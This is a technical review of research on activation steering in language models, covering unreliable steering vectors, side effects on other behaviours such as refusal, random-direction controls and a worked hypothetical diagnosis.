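Steering can have the intended effect on average but the opposite effect on some prompts. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 multiple-choice datasets, each about one behaviour. For each dataset, they computed a steering vector as a difference of means over 250 examples and tested it on 500 others. They measured how much steering raised the logit of the answer that shows the behaviour relative to the other answer. The average effect was positive, but steering had the opposite effect on about a third of the test prompts. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

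Sampling error is probably not the main reason. Vectors fitted to random draws of 5–30 examples varied widely, but those fitted to 200–500 examples had pairwise cosines above 0.99. If each fitted vector is the true vector plus an independent, perpendicular error, the cosine between two fitted vectors equals the true vector's share of their squared length, so the error's share is below 1%. Large draws from a dataset of 1,000 overlap, so vectors fitted to separate samples would have somewhat lower cosines.

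Even a 1% error could matter if it lay in highly sensitive directions, but it could not explain the reversals by itself. Steering adds the same vector on every prompt, so if the later layers responded the same way each time, the effect would always have the same sign. A reversal therefore means the Jacobian differs between prompts.

The training examples can indicate whether a steering vector will be unreliable. Braun and colleagues compared each steering vector with the activation differences of the individual training pairs used to compute it. Where these differences pointed in similar directions, steering had larger effects and fewer reversals. Steering also worked better where the activations for the two kinds of answer separated cleanly along the steering direction.

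Averaging over more pairs of examples makes a steering vector more precise, but it doesn't make the behaviour more coherent across those pairs. Suppose each pair's difference deviates from the mean difference by 1.4 times the mean's length. A typical pair then has a cosine of only 0.58 with the mean, but two vectors, each averaged from 250 such pairs, have a cosine of 0.99 with each other. Braun's master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, concludes that adding one vector is too simple an edit for behaviours that the model represents nonlinearly. The results fit this explanation, but a correlation across datasets cannot prove it.

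Braun and colleagues also fitted vectors using seven kinds of prompt, which differed in whether they included the answer, an instruction or worked examples. Pairs of vectors for the same behaviour had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but the vectors steered about equally well. This resembles the earlier finding that different vectors can have the same measured effect. Collecting more prompts of one kind would not show which kind to use.

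### Steering compared with prompting

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, compared 23 methods on the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. Another language model rated how clearly each reply expressed the target concept, from 0 to 2. To score side effects, they divided the loss on each of eleven measures by that measure's range, then averaged the results. The measures included fluency, mathematics, social bias and resistance to jailbreaks.

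Every activation method that expressed the concept more strongly than a written prompt also caused larger average side effects. For example, A-PSR, which learns a vector and adjusts its strength at each token, raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger one, with average losses of 11% and 12% of the range. The result does not depend much on how the eleven measures are weighted. In more than 99.8% of a million random weightings, no other method beat prompting on both concept strength and side effects. When the weights favoured only a few measures, the figures were 89% and 92%.

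Prompting's advantage may not extend to removing a concept. Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, tested adding and removing concepts on base and instruction-tuned versions of four models. Prompting and fine-tuning were better than steering at adding a concept but worse at reducing toxicity. Steering was also much less effective on the instruction-tuned versions, the only kind that Yang and colleagues tested. When steering did add a concept, the replies were less fluent, partly because the models repeated themselves.

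Poorly determined directions don't explain the ranking of the methods well. On the larger Gemma model, difference of means achieved a relatively large share of its full effect with only a few training examples, while A-PSR needed many more. Yet methods without optimisation, such as difference of means, generally had worse trade-offs, plausibly because nothing in their construction penalises unwanted changes in the output.

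Yang and colleagues also tested the methods in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The table gives the results for the smaller model. All three scores range from 0 to 2.

| Method | Gain in concept score, English | Gain, other languages | Loss of relevance, English | Loss, other languages | Loss of fluency, English | Loss, other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
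| Difference of means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

The steering vector was equally effective in the other languages but did more than twice the damage. The vector, including any error in it, was the same in every language, so the extra damage must have come from how the later layers responded.

Weak steering with some methods raised the smaller model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that the steering did not target. When Yang and colleagues reversed the steering direction, the gain disappeared or became a loss. Damage that grows with the square of the step size would be the same in both directions, so the difference suggests a link between the concept and the abilities that MMLU tests.

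### How much capability steering costs

In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models with 7–8 billion parameters on seven behaviours, in both directions, for 56 combinations. For each combination, Raj chose the steering strength that changed behaviour most while keeping accuracy loss on three benchmarks within a fixed limit. To be cautious, Raj applied the limit to the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy. Raj then tested the chosen strength on new questions.

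| Permitted loss | Combinations with a usable strength | Passed both tests on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 24 | 9 (37.5%) |
| 3 points | 55 | 40 (72.7%) |
| 5 points | 56 | 43 (76.8%) |

Steering shifted the probability of the chosen answer by an average of 0.125 in the data used for selection and 0.124 in new data. Most failures came from the capability limit rather than a weaker effect on behaviour, and statistical noise probably contributed at the 1-point budget. Even if steering changes 5% of the answers to 1,500 questions, half for better and half for worse, the lower end of the confidence interval for the change in accuracy is about 1.1 points below zero.

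Steering still had side effects outside the three protected benchmarks. At the 3-point budget, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.6% on average. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 10.2 points, though each test had only 64 questions and the drop was clear in just 14 of the 56 cases. Larger edits tended to do more damage: the rise in the model's loss on Wikipedia text had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the length of the edit relative to the activation. This does not show that the edits were too large for the linear approximation, because side effects also grow with edit size in a linear system.

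Comparing positive and negative steering is more informative. Raj had another language model rate free-form replies from 0 to 4 for the steered behaviour. Half the difference between the effects of positive and negative steering estimates the part of the effect that changes sign when the steering does, and the average of the two effects estimates the part that stays the same.

| Behaviour | Negative steering | Unsteered | Positive steering | Part that reverses | Part that does not |
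|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 1.35 | 2.29 | 2.77 | 0.71 | −0.23 |
| Refusal | 2.25 | 2.62 | 2.51 | 0.13 | −0.24 |
| Hallucination | 2.08 | 1.86 | 2.08 | 0 | 0.22 |

The split is rough because the positive and negative strengths could differ, but steering clearly controlled sycophancy, while it raised hallucination by the same amount in both directions. A linear response cannot rise in both directions, so too large a step or a curved response explains the hallucination result better than an error in the vector does.

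### Steering one behaviour and measuring 67

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, steered Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B towards about 50 behaviours each. They used 96 prompts at five steering strengths, all low enough to avoid degenerate text. A separate model rated every reply on 67 behaviours, almost all on a scale from 1 to 4. They then fitted a straight line to each behaviour's ratings against steering strength.

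Steering one behaviour significantly changed 33–50% of the others (about 22–33 behaviours). The median significant change was 0.20–0.25 points over the range of steering strengths. In a small check, steering along random directions changed the ratings by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength, so a general sensitivity to any edit of that length cannot explain the side effects.

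Oversized steps probably don't explain the side effects either. A statistical test rejected a straight-line fit in 12–23% of cases, more than the 5% expected by chance, but adding a curved term improved the fit only slightly.

The side effects followed a common pattern, with one axis, from terse to elaborate replies, accounting for about 64% of the variance in the effects. In unsteered replies, the main axis accounted for only 9–10%, so the pattern does not simply reflect how the behaviours vary together in ordinary text. It would arise if the network responded strongly to only a few directions, because many different vectors would then cause similar changes. It would also arise if all the steering vectors shared a component.

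Side effects were often asymmetric. In 18–26% of the pairs of behaviours that significantly affected each other, the two effects had opposite signs. In Gemma-3-4B, for example, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

Neither curvature nor ill-conditioning is necessary for this. Suppose the steering vectors for behaviours A and B are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and an activation (x, y) produces the scores

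A = x + 0.5y and B = −0.5x + y

Steering towards A raises A by 1 and lowers B by 0.5. Steering towards B raises B by 1 and A by 0.5. The steering vectors are perpendicular, the response is linear, and the map from activations to scores has a condition number (κ) of 1.

The cosine between two steering vectors is the same in both directions, so it cannot predict side effects that are stronger in one direction than the other. It explained at most 19% of the variance in the measured effects, and the best variant explained 23%. Raj also found a weak rank correlation of 0.29 between the cosine of two vectors and the effect of one on the other's behaviour. The size of the effect was almost unrelated to the size of the cosine.

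Ong and colleagues forecast the side effects of steering using only unsteered text. They fitted a ridge regression W that predicts a later layer's activation from the edited layer's, and a linear probe r for each behaviour's rating. The predicted effect of steering vector v on that behaviour is proportional to rᵀWv. For the 10% of effects it predicted to be largest, the method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. Cosine similarity scored 66–75%, which was not significantly different from the method's score. The method was better than cosine similarity at ranking the side effects of a new steering vector, with average rank correlations of 0.35–0.39 compared with 0.14–0.28.

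Fitting W is sensitive to regularisation. As the ridge term grows without limit, the rank correlation falls to 0.08–0.19. The ridge values that gave the best forecasts were larger than those that best reconstructed activations. Truncation, which keeps only the main directions, gave worse forecasts than ridge. This sensitivity is not evidence of ill-conditioning in the steering vectors, which are plain differences of means.

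### Side effects of sparse-autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features, and many of them match a recognisable concept. One can steer by adding a feature's direction to the activation. The autoencoder is trained on a large amount of text, so the direction is not limited by small samples the way an ordinary steering vector is.

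In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) steered with 300 features in each of four models and measured stability and collateral. Stability is the average absolute cosine between the change in the logits on one text and the average change over all texts, so 1 means the change always lies along the same line. Collateral is the number of features in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

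Duan predicted both from statistics of the unsteered model, picked features expected to steer cleanly or messily, and tested them on new texts. Each cell gives the average for the "clean" group, then the "messy" group. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Model | Stability | Collateral |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.68 / 0.71 |
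| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.21 / 0.28* |

The side effects of steering may have different causes in different models. In GPT-2 small, the best predictor of how many later features moved was how closely a feature's direction resembled its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which suggests that overlapping concepts were the cause. In Llama, the best predictor was the size of the feature's direct effect on the logits, which suggests that a strong response was the cause. Both correlations were about 0.47, so much of the variation remains unexplained.

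In Gemma and Llama, steering along a fixed direction changed the logits in quite different ways from text to text, and a more accurate estimate of the direction would not fix that. Pythia's features had very consistent effects across texts, so some directions are stable. Step size also played a part in GPT-2 small, where the clean group's advantage in collateral effects shrank when the steering strength was doubled.

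### What random directions can show

Comparing a steering vector with random directions can show whether an effect is specific to the vector, but the choice of control matters. Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026), in *SteerCheck*, match directions by their effect on unrelated prompts instead of their length. For a direction v added with multiplier c, the quadratic formula gives an off-target KL of

K ≈ ½c²vᵀFv

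where F is the average of the metric G over those prompts. A behaviour score with gradient s changes by about c·sᵀv. Solving the first formula for c gives

change in score ≈ √(2K) · sᵀv / √(vᵀFv)

When K is the same for every direction, one direction can outperform another only by moving the score more for the same disturbance. Matching length instead lets vᵀFv vary between directions, so a vector can look special just because the network is sensitive to it.

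Luo and colleagues tested a steering vector against sycophancy in Qwen3-14B and compared it with 320 directions of each of three kinds. They made one of these kinds by randomly flipping the sign of each training pair's difference before averaging. They adjusted every direction to an off-target KL of about 0.1 nats. The steering vector raised the score by 4.23.

| Control directions | 95th percentile of effect | Number that beat the steering vector | Standard deviation of cosine with the steering vector |
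|---|---|---|---|
| Random in the whole space | 2.35 | 0 | 0.014 |
| Random within the eight main axes of the activations | 3.84 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Random signs | 4.12 | 4 | 0.58 |

Control directions made by randomly flipping the signs of the pair differences are meant to remove the concept, but a quarter of them had a cosine above 0.5 with the real steering vector. If all the pair differences were parallel, any combination of signs would give a vector along the same line, and rescaling would turn it into the steering vector or its opposite. The control is therefore least informative when the behaviour is most coherent. Adding more pairs doesn't help, because the control vector's component along the steering vector shrinks at the same rate as its total length, so the cosine does not tend to fall.

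Raj compared steering with three controls: random directions of equal length, directions with random signs, and directions with equal off-target KL. All three had average effects close to zero, compared with 0.124 for steering. But in Llama 3.1, steering's effect exceeded the 97.5th percentile of the random-sign directions in only 53% of cases, compared with 91% for random directions of equal length. This is probably because many random-sign directions can lie close to the steering vector or its opposite, even though their effects average out to zero.

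These controls support the claim that a steering vector's effect on its target behaviour is specific to that vector. They do not explain the side effects, because the comparisons used only the target score. For example, determining whether a loss of refusal is specific to a conciseness vector requires comparing refusal under that vector and under the controls.

Even a vector that passes most of these tests can fail on individual prompts. Reversing the sycophancy vector changed the score by −3.90, nearly the opposite of the 4.23 change from adding it. But the scores on at least seven of the 128 test questions moved by 1.5 or more in the wrong direction.

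### Tests that separate the causes

For each cause, the table gives the result expected if that cause acted alone. "Matched random directions" are random directions with the same off-target KL as the steering vector.

| Cause | Refit on new data | Increase the ridge | Matched random directions | Remove the most sensitive directions from the edit | Halve the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly determined direction | Side effects vary between fits | Fits agree more and side effects shrink | Often have similar side effects | Side effects shrink if the error lies there | Wanted and unwanted effects both halve |
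| Strong network response | Side effects persist | No consistent change | Often have similar side effects | Side effects shrink | Both halve |
| Step too large | Side effects persist | Helps only by shortening the edit | Often have similar side effects | Helps if it shortens the response | Side effects fall by more than half |
| Incoherent concept | Reversals persist on the same prompts | Reversals persist | Rarely match the average wanted effect | Reversals persist | Reversals persist |
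| Correlated concepts | Side effects persist | Little change | Have smaller effects on the correlated behaviour | Wanted and unwanted effects shrink together | Both halve |

A comparison of refitted vectors should cover the behaviour they produce as well as their cosines. Yang and colleagues, for example, fit each method to five different sets of 24 examples and calculate how much the improvement in a combined score for concept, relevance and fluency varies. They also turn off random sampling when generating replies, so that chance differences in wording are not mistaken for differences between the vectors. Applying the same procedure to each side effect separately would directly test whether the direction is poorly determined.

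A ridge sweep, which refits the edit at several ridge strengths, makes sense only if the fit involves a matrix inverse, so it doesn't apply to a plain difference of means. For a covariance-corrected vector, a larger ridge also shortens the vector, so each edit should be rescaled to keep the wanted effect constant. If ill-conditioning causes the side effect, a larger ridge should reduce both the side effect and the variation between refits. A smaller side effect alone is not enough evidence, because the ridge may have moved the edit towards a better direction.

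Another check is to estimate the length of the fitting error from the refits, then add a perturbation of that length along the Jacobian's most sensitive direction. If this hardly changes the side effect, and the response is roughly linear, an error of that size cannot be the cause. A perturbation of the same length along the least sensitive direction should have almost no effect. If it has a large effect, the Jacobian does not reliably predict the effects of edits of that size. Both checks should cover several prompts.

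Halving the step to test whether it was too large works best with continuous measures such as logits. Accuracy changes only when one answer overtakes another, so it can fall abruptly even if every logit responds linearly. Off-target KL is quadratic in the step size even for small edits, so halving the step can cut it to a quarter even if the original step was not too large.

### A hypothetical diagnosis

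Suppose a team steers a model towards concise replies. In this example, with invented numbers, the conciseness score rises by 0.8 as intended, but the share of harmful requests the model refuses drops from 85% to 73%.

The team fitted a covariance-corrected vector to 200 examples per class. As in the running example, the activation's first two coordinates have variances of 1 and 0.01, the true direction is (1, 0), and the fitted direction is (1, 1). Each unit along the first coordinate raises conciseness by 0.8 and lowers refusal by 3 percentage points. Each unit along the second lowers refusal by 9 points and doesn't affect conciseness. The other 998 coordinates have no effect. The team doesn't know any of this and can only run tests.

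Halving the step gives a conciseness gain of 0.4 and a 6-point drop in refusal. The ratio of the gain to the drop is unchanged, so the step was not too large.

Random directions of the same length typically change refusal by only 0.4 points, which makes the 12-point loss look specific to conciseness. But the steering vector also has a much larger off-target KL. Suppose this is

½(0.02δ₁² + 0.18δ₂²)

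for an edit with components δ₁ and δ₂. The steering vector then has a KL of 0.1 nats, while random directions of equal length average 0.0002. If the team lengthens each random direction until its KL is also 0.1, and the response stays linear, about a fifth of them change refusal by at least 12 points. The loss is therefore not unusual for an edit that disturbs the model this much.

Next, the team removes the edit's component along the most sensitive direction, the second coordinate. The loss of refusal shrinks to 3 points and conciseness does not change. Most of the side effect therefore comes from a component that isn't needed for conciseness, but this test can't show whether that component is a real part of the difference between the classes or an error.

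We can answer that question by refitting on new data. The table shows the original fit and four refits, leaving out the smaller errors in the first coordinate. The last column uses a ridge of 0.03.

| Fitted direction without ridge | Change in refusal without ridge | Change in refusal with ridge |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the original | −12.0 | −5.2 |
| (1, −0.6) | +2.4 | −1.6 |
| (1, 0.3) | −5.7 | −3.6 |
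| (1, −1.2) | +7.8 | −0.2 |
| (1, 0.5) | −7.5 | −4.0 |

Without the ridge, the change in refusal varies by almost 20 points across refits and changes sign, so the second component is mostly error. The ridge reduces this range to 5 points and lowers the gain in conciseness only from 0.80 to 0.78. In this case ill-conditioning caused most of the side effect, and the network's sensitivity to the badly determined direction made it worse. If every refit had instead lowered refusal by about 12 points, neither more data nor a ridge would have been the right remedy.

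The average change in refusal is about −3 points with or without the ridge. It comes from a real link between conciseness and refusal in the model, so even a perfect estimate of the direction would still produce it. To remove it, the team would have to constrain the edit to leave refusal unchanged. The edit (1, −1/3) does this and still raises conciseness by 0.8, but its off-target KL is 0.02 nats, twice that of the true direction.
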